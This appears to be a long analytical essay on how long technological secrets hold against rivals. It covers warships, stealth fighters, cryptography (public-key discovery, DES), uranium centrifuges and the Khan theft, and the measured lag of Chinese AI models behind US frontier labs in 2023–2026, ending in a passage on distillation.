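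Gilli and Gilli's two main cases are a battleship and a fighter. Britain commissioned *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, although it had little access to British technology and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the ship. The United States brought the F-22 stealth fighter into service in 2005, and China had far more help in copying it. Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and reached about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the project began, which was about as long as the F-22 had taken. The J-20 still lacked the engines intended for it, and Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior to the F-22.

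Even the original owner of a technology can lose the ability to make it. In the 1990s and 2000s the US Department of Energy, whose plants make the country's nuclear warheads, repeatedly failed to reproduce a warhead material code-named Fogbank, because most of the people who had made it had left. The effort took ten years and cost more than 90 million dollars before it succeeded. But the department also had few written records of the process, so some of the missing knowledge may have been of a kind that could have been written down.

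Two chosen cases, a quick imitation from 1906 and a slow one from the 2000s, cannot establish a trend by themselves. The J-20's long development also does not show how long it would have taken without the stolen files, since China had started with little more than Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Gilli and Gilli put the cost advantage of copying at only 14 to 20 per cent, but the prices they quote, 100 to 120 million dollars for a J-20 against 143 million for an F-22, give 16 to 30 per cent. In another of their examples, the obstacle to copying had a simple remedy. Soviet spies obtained the design of quiet American submarine propellers, but Soviet machines could not cut them accurately enough, so in the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought machines that could from the Japanese firm Toshiba.

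The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that it was remarkable how few countries had acquired stealth, given that the physics behind it dates from the nineteenth century. Farley's point has become stronger since then, because China has shown a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and flown prototypes of a later generation.

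Gilli and Gilli make a strong case that stealing the F-22 files did not give China an equal aircraft when it needed one. By the same reasoning, the United States would have lost little more by publishing the drawings, because China's main obstacle was learning to build the aircraft.

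## Ciphers, centrifuges and a bomb designed from open sources, 1954–1997

A rival who steals the idea for a cipher has much less left to do than one who steals the drawings of a stealth fighter. The idea may fit on a page and need only a computer, while the fighter still takes years of learning how to manufacture it. In the model F = max(K, M) + A, the cipher thief already has the materials and needs little time for assembly and testing, so secrecy delays the rival by nearly as long as the secret holds. Two cryptographic secrets from the 1970s show how long that can be, because people inside and outside government made the same discoveries and dated their work.

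### Coded messages without a shared key

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, as German operators shared the daily settings of Enigma. Distributing these keys was a constant problem for armed forces, and James Ellis worked on it at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought a recipient obviously had to know something an eavesdropper did not, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative, which seemed impossible.

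Ellis changed his mind after reading an anonymous Bell Telephone report from October 1944. The report suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line and then subtract it, since they knew what they had added. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared key because the recipient helped disguise the message. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary ciphers could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that in theory they could. He set out the proof in an internal report in January 1970.

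His proof uses three enormous hypothetical look-up tables that anyone may own. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender. The sender enciphers the message with x and the second table, and the recipient deciphers it with k and the third. An eavesdropper sees x but cannot work back to k if the first table is random enough.

Nobody could build such tables, so GCHQ needed a calculation to replace them. Ellis was weak in number theory and left the search to others. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks proposed that the recipient multiply two large prime numbers and send out the product. Anyone can use the product to encipher a message, but deciphering it requires the two primes, and recovering them from a large product is extremely hard.

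Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, reported a related scheme in January 1974 and later thought of a simpler one, in which two people agree on a key while others listen. Suppose they openly choose the numbers 2 and 29. The first person secretly picks 5, works out 2⁵ = 32, divides by 29 and sends the remainder, 3. The second secretly picks 12, works out 2¹² = 4,096 and sends the remainder, 7. The first then raises 7 to the power 5, and the second raises 3 to the power 12. After dividing by 29, both have a remainder of 16, which is their key. An eavesdropper who has seen 2, 29, 3 and 7 would have to find which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3. Trying every power is quick with numbers this small, but infeasible when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

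In June 1976 the American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publicly suggested that secret communication might not need a shared key. Their paper that November described Williamson's key agreement almost exactly. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described the cipher now known as RSA, of which Cocks's version is a special case.

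| Result | At GCHQ | In public | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers need no shared key | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Cipher based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | Between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |

The last date at GCHQ is vague because Williamson did not write up the idea until long after he had it.

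According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), GCHQ released Ellis's account in December 1997, a few days after his death. Ellis cited dated internal reports, which makes the claim less suspect despite the 20-year delay, and *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. By 1997 the methods had been public for two decades, and GCHQ had been keeping only the history secret.

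GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's cipher, while outside researchers took 10 months to get from Diffie and Hellman's suggestion to RSA. In both cases people knew or strongly suspected that a solution existed, but in 1976 any mathematician who read the paper could look for it. The comparison is imperfect because Rivest and his colleagues could also build on the November paper. In 1977 Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented a quite different kind of cipher that GCHQ had not found, though it turned out to be weak.

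### The attack that IBM kept quiet

In May 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards invited the public to submit ciphers for protecting sensitive but unclassified data. None of the submissions met the bureau's criteria, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by its successor, NIST. IBM answered a second call in August 1974, and its cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design.

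Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers of DES, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 the IBM team knew of a powerful way to break ciphers and had designed DES to resist it. The team called the method the T attack, and outsiders later named it differential cryptanalysis.

The attack follows the difference between two messages instead of the messages themselves. DES combines the message with the key one binary digit at a time, writing 0 where the two digits match and 1 where they differ. For example, the messages 0110 and 0011 differ in the second and fourth places. Combining each with the key 1011 gives 1101 and 1000, which differ in the same places. Any other key would leave the same difference, so an attacker knows how the two results differ without knowing the key.

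DES then passes the digits through look-up tables, which are meant to make the difference unpredictable but leave some output differences more likely than others. For one table and one input difference, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference, when an even spread would give 2. The attacker gets someone with the key to encipher many pairs of chosen messages and looks for a pair whose difference has followed the most likely path through all 16 rounds of the cipher, because such a pair reveals information about the key.

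IBM chose its tables so that no output difference would come from more than 8 of the 32 pairs, and connected them so that any path had to pass through many of them. Because the odds multiply, a path with at most a one-in-four chance at each of 20 tables succeeds at most about once in a trillion attempts. By the published estimate, breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

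The designers discussed publication with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, which had advised them on the cipher. They decided not to explain the design, because doing so would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers and weakened the American lead in cryptography. Many outsiders took the silence as a sign that the agency had hidden a trap door in DES.

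Public researchers found the attack in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used part of the idea to break a short version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. That year Eli Biham and Adi Shamir also began to study the method. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES at a conference in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon followed with several papers. The secret had held for about 16 years, nearly five times as long as Cocks's cipher and two and a half times as long as Ellis's proof.

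A shortage of researchers is part of the explanation. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes civilian work in the early 1970s as haphazard, with almost no published papers. But the people who discovered public-key cryptography came from the same tiny field, so its size cannot explain why one secret lasted so much longer than the other. They were working on a well-known practical problem, and once Diffie and Hellman suggested it could be solved, others knew what to look for. Researchers studying ciphers like DES had no such clue, because nobody had announced that a general attack on them existed.

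The strength of DES probably also protected the secret. DES was the obvious target for anyone who wanted to make a name by breaking a cipher, but IBM had strengthened it against this method, so a researcher who tried a half-formed version on DES would have seen little sign that it worked. The method's first public success was against FEAL, whose designers had no access to IBM's knowledge. The published DES tables contained a clue, and researchers worked out several of IBM's design rules from them, but those who expected a trap door were looking for a weakness rather than a defence.

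Murphy's paper appeared within about a year of Shamir's unexplained demonstration. The demonstration may not have prompted Murphy, since den Boer's work had already given him a starting point, but it showed cryptographers that a better attack on DES was possible.

The secret held for sixteen years against researchers who published their work. Soviet codebreakers, whom the NSA had more reason to worry about, may have found the attack earlier or later. Secrecy also harmed civilian users, because other designers kept building ciphers without knowing that they needed to protect them against the attack.

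### Centrifuges after the war

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. The American bomb project favoured this method early on. In 1941 Jesse Beams's centrifuge work at the University of Virginia received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. But his machines kept breaking down, and the project dropped them in 1944.

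*Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012) summarises research by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who found that the centrifuge could have worked at the time. In the early 1950s Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, whom the Soviet Union had captured, solved nearly all of Beams's mechanical problems with a low-friction bearing, looser supports and an electromagnetic drive. Engineers already knew the techniques behind all three before the bomb project. Ord thinks the wartime teams in both countries settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. The American managers had put all the centrifuge work in Beams's laboratory, so no other group was trying a different design.

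The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, American intelligence agents intercepted him that summer and eventually persuaded him to repeat his work at the University of Virginia, Beams's own university. He spent part of 1958 and 1959 there showing how to make the machine work, and the project's reports appear to have been unclassified. Zippe needed no stolen drawings to carry the Soviet advance abroad, because an engineer who changes countries can easily bring the tacit knowledge that a spy would struggle to capture with a camera.

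American officials had tried to restrict centrifuges even before the technology worked well. In 1954 they stopped a German firm from selling three to Brazil, although the machines were so weak that producing enough uranium for a bomb would have taken many years. The Brazilians got them a few years later. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015) follows the broader effort that began in 1960, after Zippe's results had shown that a small, hidden plant was feasible. In February 1960 Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated how long different countries would need to produce bomb material with centrifuges. Its estimates were about 5 years for an industrial country such as Sweden, about 6.5 for a country such as Brazil or Israel, and about 8 for a non-industrial country with outside help.

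Between 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify new centrifuge work. Few of those involved expected the secrecy to last long. British experts pointed out that enough had already been published to build centrifuges that were inefficient but could still produce bomb-grade uranium. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, thought the practical know-how was still worth protecting. At a closed hearing a senator asked how secret the method could be if the Russians already had it. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, admitted that controlling it might be almost impossible but said "it is worth trying".

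The negotiations to keep centrifuge designs secret drew attention to the machine. Someone leaked the talks to a trade magazine that summer, and in October a front-page story in the *New York Times* helped make the centrifuge's potential known around the world. Secrecy also kept Americans out of the field. By late 1966 only 495 had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

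In a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense*, edited by Sokolski (2014), Kemp counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 14 of which developed, without foreign help, machines good enough for making weapons. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in one or two years. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) adds that once-secret British and American government studies supported his view that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge.

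There is strong evidence that small teams can build a centrifuge, but weaker evidence of how often they succeed, because a list of countries that succeeded leaves out those that tried and gave up. Later teams that worked without foreign help still knew that the machine worked, and much of the design had been published. A plant also takes much more than a prototype, because it needs thousands of machines connected together. In 1960 Union Carbide knew of nobody who had successfully run even two connected machines.

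### What Khan's theft was worth

The best-known loss of centrifuge secrets was a theft by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm and contractor for URENCO, the company through which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly enriched uranium. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Late that year, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), the Dutch plant asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges and left him alone with them for 16 days. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with stolen blueprints.

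Accounts disagree about how much warning the Dutch had. According to the Carnegie chronology, Dutch intelligence was monitoring Khan soon after he was hired, because he asked technical questions unrelated to his work. *Part 1* (2021), an online history of the affair, finds no grounds for suspecting him before 1975. On either account, the 1960 agreement held against Pakistan for about 15 years and failed because a contractor gave a foreign employee access to secret documents.

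In *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, Aftergood (2009) reports Khan's later claim that Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, reached 90 per cent uranium-235 by early 1983 and had a weapon ready in December 1984. By his dates, Pakistan took about seven years from Khan's return to make bomb-grade uranium with stolen designs. That is between Union Carbide's estimate for Brazil or Israel and its estimate for a non-industrial country, neither of which assumed theft. The estimates may have been too optimistic, so the theft could still have saved years, but it plainly did not let Pakistan make bomb-grade uranium quickly. Burr notes that Khan also needed a secret purchasing network to get the equipment.

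Khan's organisation later sold the technology to other countries, including Libya, which never got a bomb from it. In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2014), Kemp says Libya's own political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have held it back. He thinks the technical barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing improved, and that the hard part now is running a research programme. A stolen design may therefore be unnecessary for a country that can run such a programme and insufficient for one that cannot.

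### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. Neither was a weapons designer. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might build a bomb. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the material the US government has released about the project. That material does not include the technical contents.

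The physicists had to imagine working for a small country that wanted a few weapons powerful enough to affect its foreign relations. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. They still needed security clearances, because American law treated any weapon design they produced as secret from the moment they thought of it.

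The designers chose an implosion bomb, although they believed they could have finished a gun-type weapon much sooner. Implosion was the more interesting problem and offered more room for development. Two reviewers at Livermore objected that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing scientific problem.

The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They held an imaginary test in April 1967 and then toured government agencies, presenting the result in the style of a television news programme. They learned only after the last briefing at Livermore that the bomb would probably have worked, with a force comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

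The physicists acknowledged two advantages over wartime Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they had two decades of published research on explosives and nuclear physics. They also had computers, an advantage they did not mention. Soviet physicists in 1946 had only the first of these advantages, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly they would have designed a bomb without spies. But it does make a long delay seem less likely for a large Soviet group.

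James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the project's report, did not think any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. Their isolation was also imperfect, since their report has a section on possible security leaks at the laboratory and in print. They never had to cast an explosive or machine plutonium, the kind of work that took Britain so long. The project estimated that a reactor and plants to make the plutonium would cost 60 million dollars to build and 10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred.

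### Who is searching, and what they know

| Problem | Who was searching | Did they know an answer existed? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on ciphers like DES | Few people at first | Not until 1989 | About 16 years after IBM |
| Ciphers without a shared key | Few people | No | 6 years 5 months after GCHQ |
| A practical cipher of this kind | Anyone who read the 1976 paper | They had good reason to think so | 10 months after the public suggestion |
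| Reliable centrifuge, wartime America | One laboratory | No | Dropped after about 4 years |
| Basic centrifuge, after 1960 | Teams of 10 to 20 in many countries | Yes | 1 to 2 years for a prototype |
| Bomb design from open sources | 2 or 3 physicists | Yes | Under 3 years |

Simple arithmetic suggests why the times differ so much. If n people search independently and each has a small chance p of finding the answer in a given year, the average wait is about 1/(np) years. In an invented example, five people who each have a 2 per cent chance will take about ten years on average. If news that an answer exists raises the number of searchers to fifty, and doubles each person's chance because they no longer give up early, the average wait falls to six months. A government that conceals a method but lets people learn that it works therefore gives up much of the protection of secrecy.

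The number of independent attempts matters, not the number of staff. Even with many more engineers, Beams's laboratory would have counted as one attempt if they had all worked on the same design. Libya's failure and Frank's remark about his three physicists both suggest that ability matters too.

The chain reaction shows that a missing fact can matter more than the number of researchers or the knowledge that something is possible. According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of it in the six years before fission became known, and three more physicists did in about a week afterwards. Learning of fission raised the rate of discovery more than four hundredfold, although there were no more physicists than before and nobody had told them that a chain reaction was possible.

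These cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Ellis wrote that professional cryptographers normally disclose a secret only when keeping it can bring no further benefit. For a technique, that usually means someone else has published it. If GCHQ or the NSA found a method in 1974 that nobody outside has found since, it would not appear in any table.

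## How long rival labs take to match leading AI models, 2023–2026

The leading AI companies keep their weights and training methods private but sell access to their models, so each release shows rivals that a new level of performance is possible. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models, while three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead the field. With so many companies working independently toward a level they know is possible, at least one should catch up quickly.

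No archive yet shows when a particular training method reached a rival AI company. Researchers instead give rival companies' models the same tests and measure how long one company takes to match another's results.

### From test scores to months

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

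pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI used 16 sets of tests and 35 models to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in May 2026. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

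The odds of success are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing. Under this formula, a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets its scale so that 200 points triple the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were better by a factor of

3^((1260 − 800) / 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success should be 12.5 to 1, or about 93 per cent. On a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 999, should solve the same two tasks about 75 and 25 per cent of the time.

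CAISI turns points into months by plotting ability against release date. It fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, those better than any earlier model from that country. The horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines is the lag, which came to about eight months.

Comparing individual models gives a similar estimate. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. If their scores were equal, the leading American models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. At that rate, the margin of error on V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, equals only about half a month of progress.

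The formula uses one number to describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking therefore gets a middling score, and the lag calculated from that score describes neither skill well.

### Results since 2023

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its own Capabilities Index. The index uses a similar formula, but also accounts for how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones. American developers made every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

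Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and put them three months behind the best models in October 2025. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, raised the figure to four months for the period since January 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but their lag is shorter than the seven-month average because that average also covers 2023 and 2024, when Chinese developers were slower to catch up.

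Individual models can be further behind than either average. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5 and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 was then eight months old and Gemini 3 Pro five months old, so Kimi K2.6 was between five and eight months behind.

### GPT-4 and the first reasoning models

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The longest lag in Epoch's range, 14 months, is probably the one for GPT-4. If so, a Chinese model first matched it around May 2024.

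Chinese developers matched OpenAI's next big advance much faster. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139 on Epoch's index, two points below o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released eleven days after R1.

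The difference in timing is probably due partly to what each advance required. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a company without enough chips could not have repeated that however well it understood the method. Reasoning came mainly from a new kind of training that developers could apply to a model they already had. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a fifth as many as GPT-4, and scored well above it. In the model F = max(K, M) + A, GPT-4's followers were waiting at least partly for M, while DeepSeek already had most of what it needed and was waiting for the idea. But Chinese developers had also become more numerous and more skilled by 2025, which would have shortened the wait for any advance.

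### Chinese models in 2026

DeepSeek thought V4 Pro was three to six months behind, not eight. CAISI notes that in the test results DeepSeek chose to publish, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for another Chinese model, released on 16 June. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. It matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, four months after that model's release in February. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between that of two Anthropic models, the older of which had been out for two months. But on a private software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was older than both of those Anthropic models.

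*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, suggests that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the leading models. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models could run any code they liked in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers did not estimate from these results how many months Kimi K3 was behind.

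Other measurements of hacking ability do give a lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for leading open-weight models through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking version of Epoch's index to assess GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model on that index.

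| Measured by | Published | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Open-weight models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months; 4 on hacking |
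| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures disagree

CAISI's results for V4 Pro show how much depends on the test. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
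| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 |

V4 Pro was close to the American models on the first three tests and far behind on the two that were not public. Developers can train a model on public questions, either deliberately or because the answers are widely available online, and a private test removes that advantage. This explains at most part of the difference, because V4 Pro was also far behind on the public hacking challenges. The mathematics and science questions had become so easy for all the leading models that their scores could hardly differ.

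Developers also choose which tests to publish. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, according to a blogger's analysis, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). None of the 35 covered hacking, biology or chemistry, and 24 tested vision or the use of software tools to carry out tasks. CAISI avoids this problem by choosing its tests before it sees any results.

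The estimated lag also differs between independent indexes. Scaling01 calculated that the American leaders had reached Kimi K3's level 1.2 to 1.6 months before it on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months before it on Epoch's. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index was short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, which Moonshot's model did well. CAISI had found the same unevenness in an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. In November 2025 that model narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, but solved fewer software problems than Opus 4, which was more than five months old.

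News reports often give the gap as a percentage of the score. Bloomberg Intelligence measured the US lead over China at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages don't measure how long the follower will take to catch up. If the leader scores 99 out of 100 on a test and the follower scores 96, the follower makes four times as many mistakes, but the gap is about 3 per cent whether it takes a month or a year to close.

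All of these measurements start from the day a company releases a model, when the leading companies often already have a better one. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Selected outside organisations got the model on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, which scored about the same on Epoch's index, on 9 June. A rival that released an equal model on 9 June would have had no lag by release date, even though Anthropic's staff had been using a comparable model for three and a half months. Chinese companies also test their models before release, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays should be added to the lag. Scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States might add about a month. The American companies also had commercial and legal reasons to hold back their strongest models in 2026,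 so the true lag was probably longer than the published one.

Part of any lag measured on hacking tests may also be the follower's choice. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced its October model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights.

### The gap at the end of 2026

In late October Kimi K3.1 Pro seemed to have almost caught up with the leading models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. A few days later Artificial Analysis changed the index, adding harder reasoning problems, real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private tests. By early December Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth with a score of 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 for the best models from OpenAI and Google.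 No Chinese model was in the top ten.

In the article *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Large Models Ahead Again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (2026) accepts that the new tests caused part of the fall, but thinks they also exposed a weakness that the old tests had missed. New American models had also come out in the meantime, so nobody can tell from the rankings alone how much of the change was real.

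Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could grow to nine months. He cited American export controls on chips, the state of Chinese chip technology and the leading companies' efforts to stop distillation.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models' hacking ability in December on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so the lag was about four months. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed about the same.

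If the leading labs speed up, a rival can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability grows. Qi cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. On CAISI's scale, a lab eight months behind a leader that gains 54 points a month trails it by 432 points. If the leader's pace doubles and the lag stays at eight months, the difference grows to 864 points.

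The lag in months also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. The figures so far measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward measure forecasts how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. In July, Scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview on Epoch's index in March 2027, 11 months after its release, although Kimi K3 was only about five months behind by the backward measure. AISI's December result suggests that Chinese models caught up faster in hacking than this forecast implied, since one had already matched Mythos Preview's successor on some tests, but it does not show how far behind they are in general ability.

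### Why a lag is not a secret's holding time

A capability lag doesn't measure how long any one secret held, because a shortage of chips can also delay the follower. Suppose a rival learns a new training method two months after the leader releases a model built with it, gets enough chips four months later, and then takes two months to train a matching model. The lag is eight months, although the secret held for only two.

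A lab's methods can also stay secret after rivals have caught up. OpenAI published neither GPT-4's weights nor its training recipe, and rivals passed it with different models, which they could build without learning exactly how OpenAI had made GPT-4.

The lag gives an upper limit on the delay caused by secrecy, assuming that openness would not have let Chinese developers overtake the Americans. Secrecy at the American companies has therefore delayed Chinese developers by at most about seven months on average since 2023, plus whatever time the leaders kept finished models to themselves. The actual delay was probably much shorter, because the followers also had far less computing power. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as many operations to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5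 and scored slightly lower.

Chips also limit the later stages of training. Qi points out that a model learning to work as an agent has to attempt tasks over and over in real or simulated software, which takes a lot of computing. Chinese companies are trying to depend less on American chips. Gul reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

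The lag also depends on what rivals get from the leaders. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. They argue that deciding whether American companies can safely slow down requires knowing how large the gap would be if they did, which cannot be inferred from the present lag. If much of China's progress comes from American models, that progress would slow too.

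## How AI know-how reaches rivals, 2023–2026

When an AI company sells access to its model, rivals can train their own models on its answers, which is a form of distillation. There is more public evidence of this than of any other way know-how leaves a company, because the seller keeps a record of the requests. Thefts by staff become public less often, and no one can record what engineers remember when they change jobs.

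### Training on another model's answers

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word and then choosing one. In the original form of distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns to match all the probabilities of a stronger one (the teacher). If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the student's, the training reduces

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A developer who can see those figures can teach the student all three at once, while an ordinary customer sees only the word that the teacher chose. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the original form is therefore impossible through the interfaces that AI companies sell. Outsiders instead collect a large number of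 written answers and train their own model to predict them.

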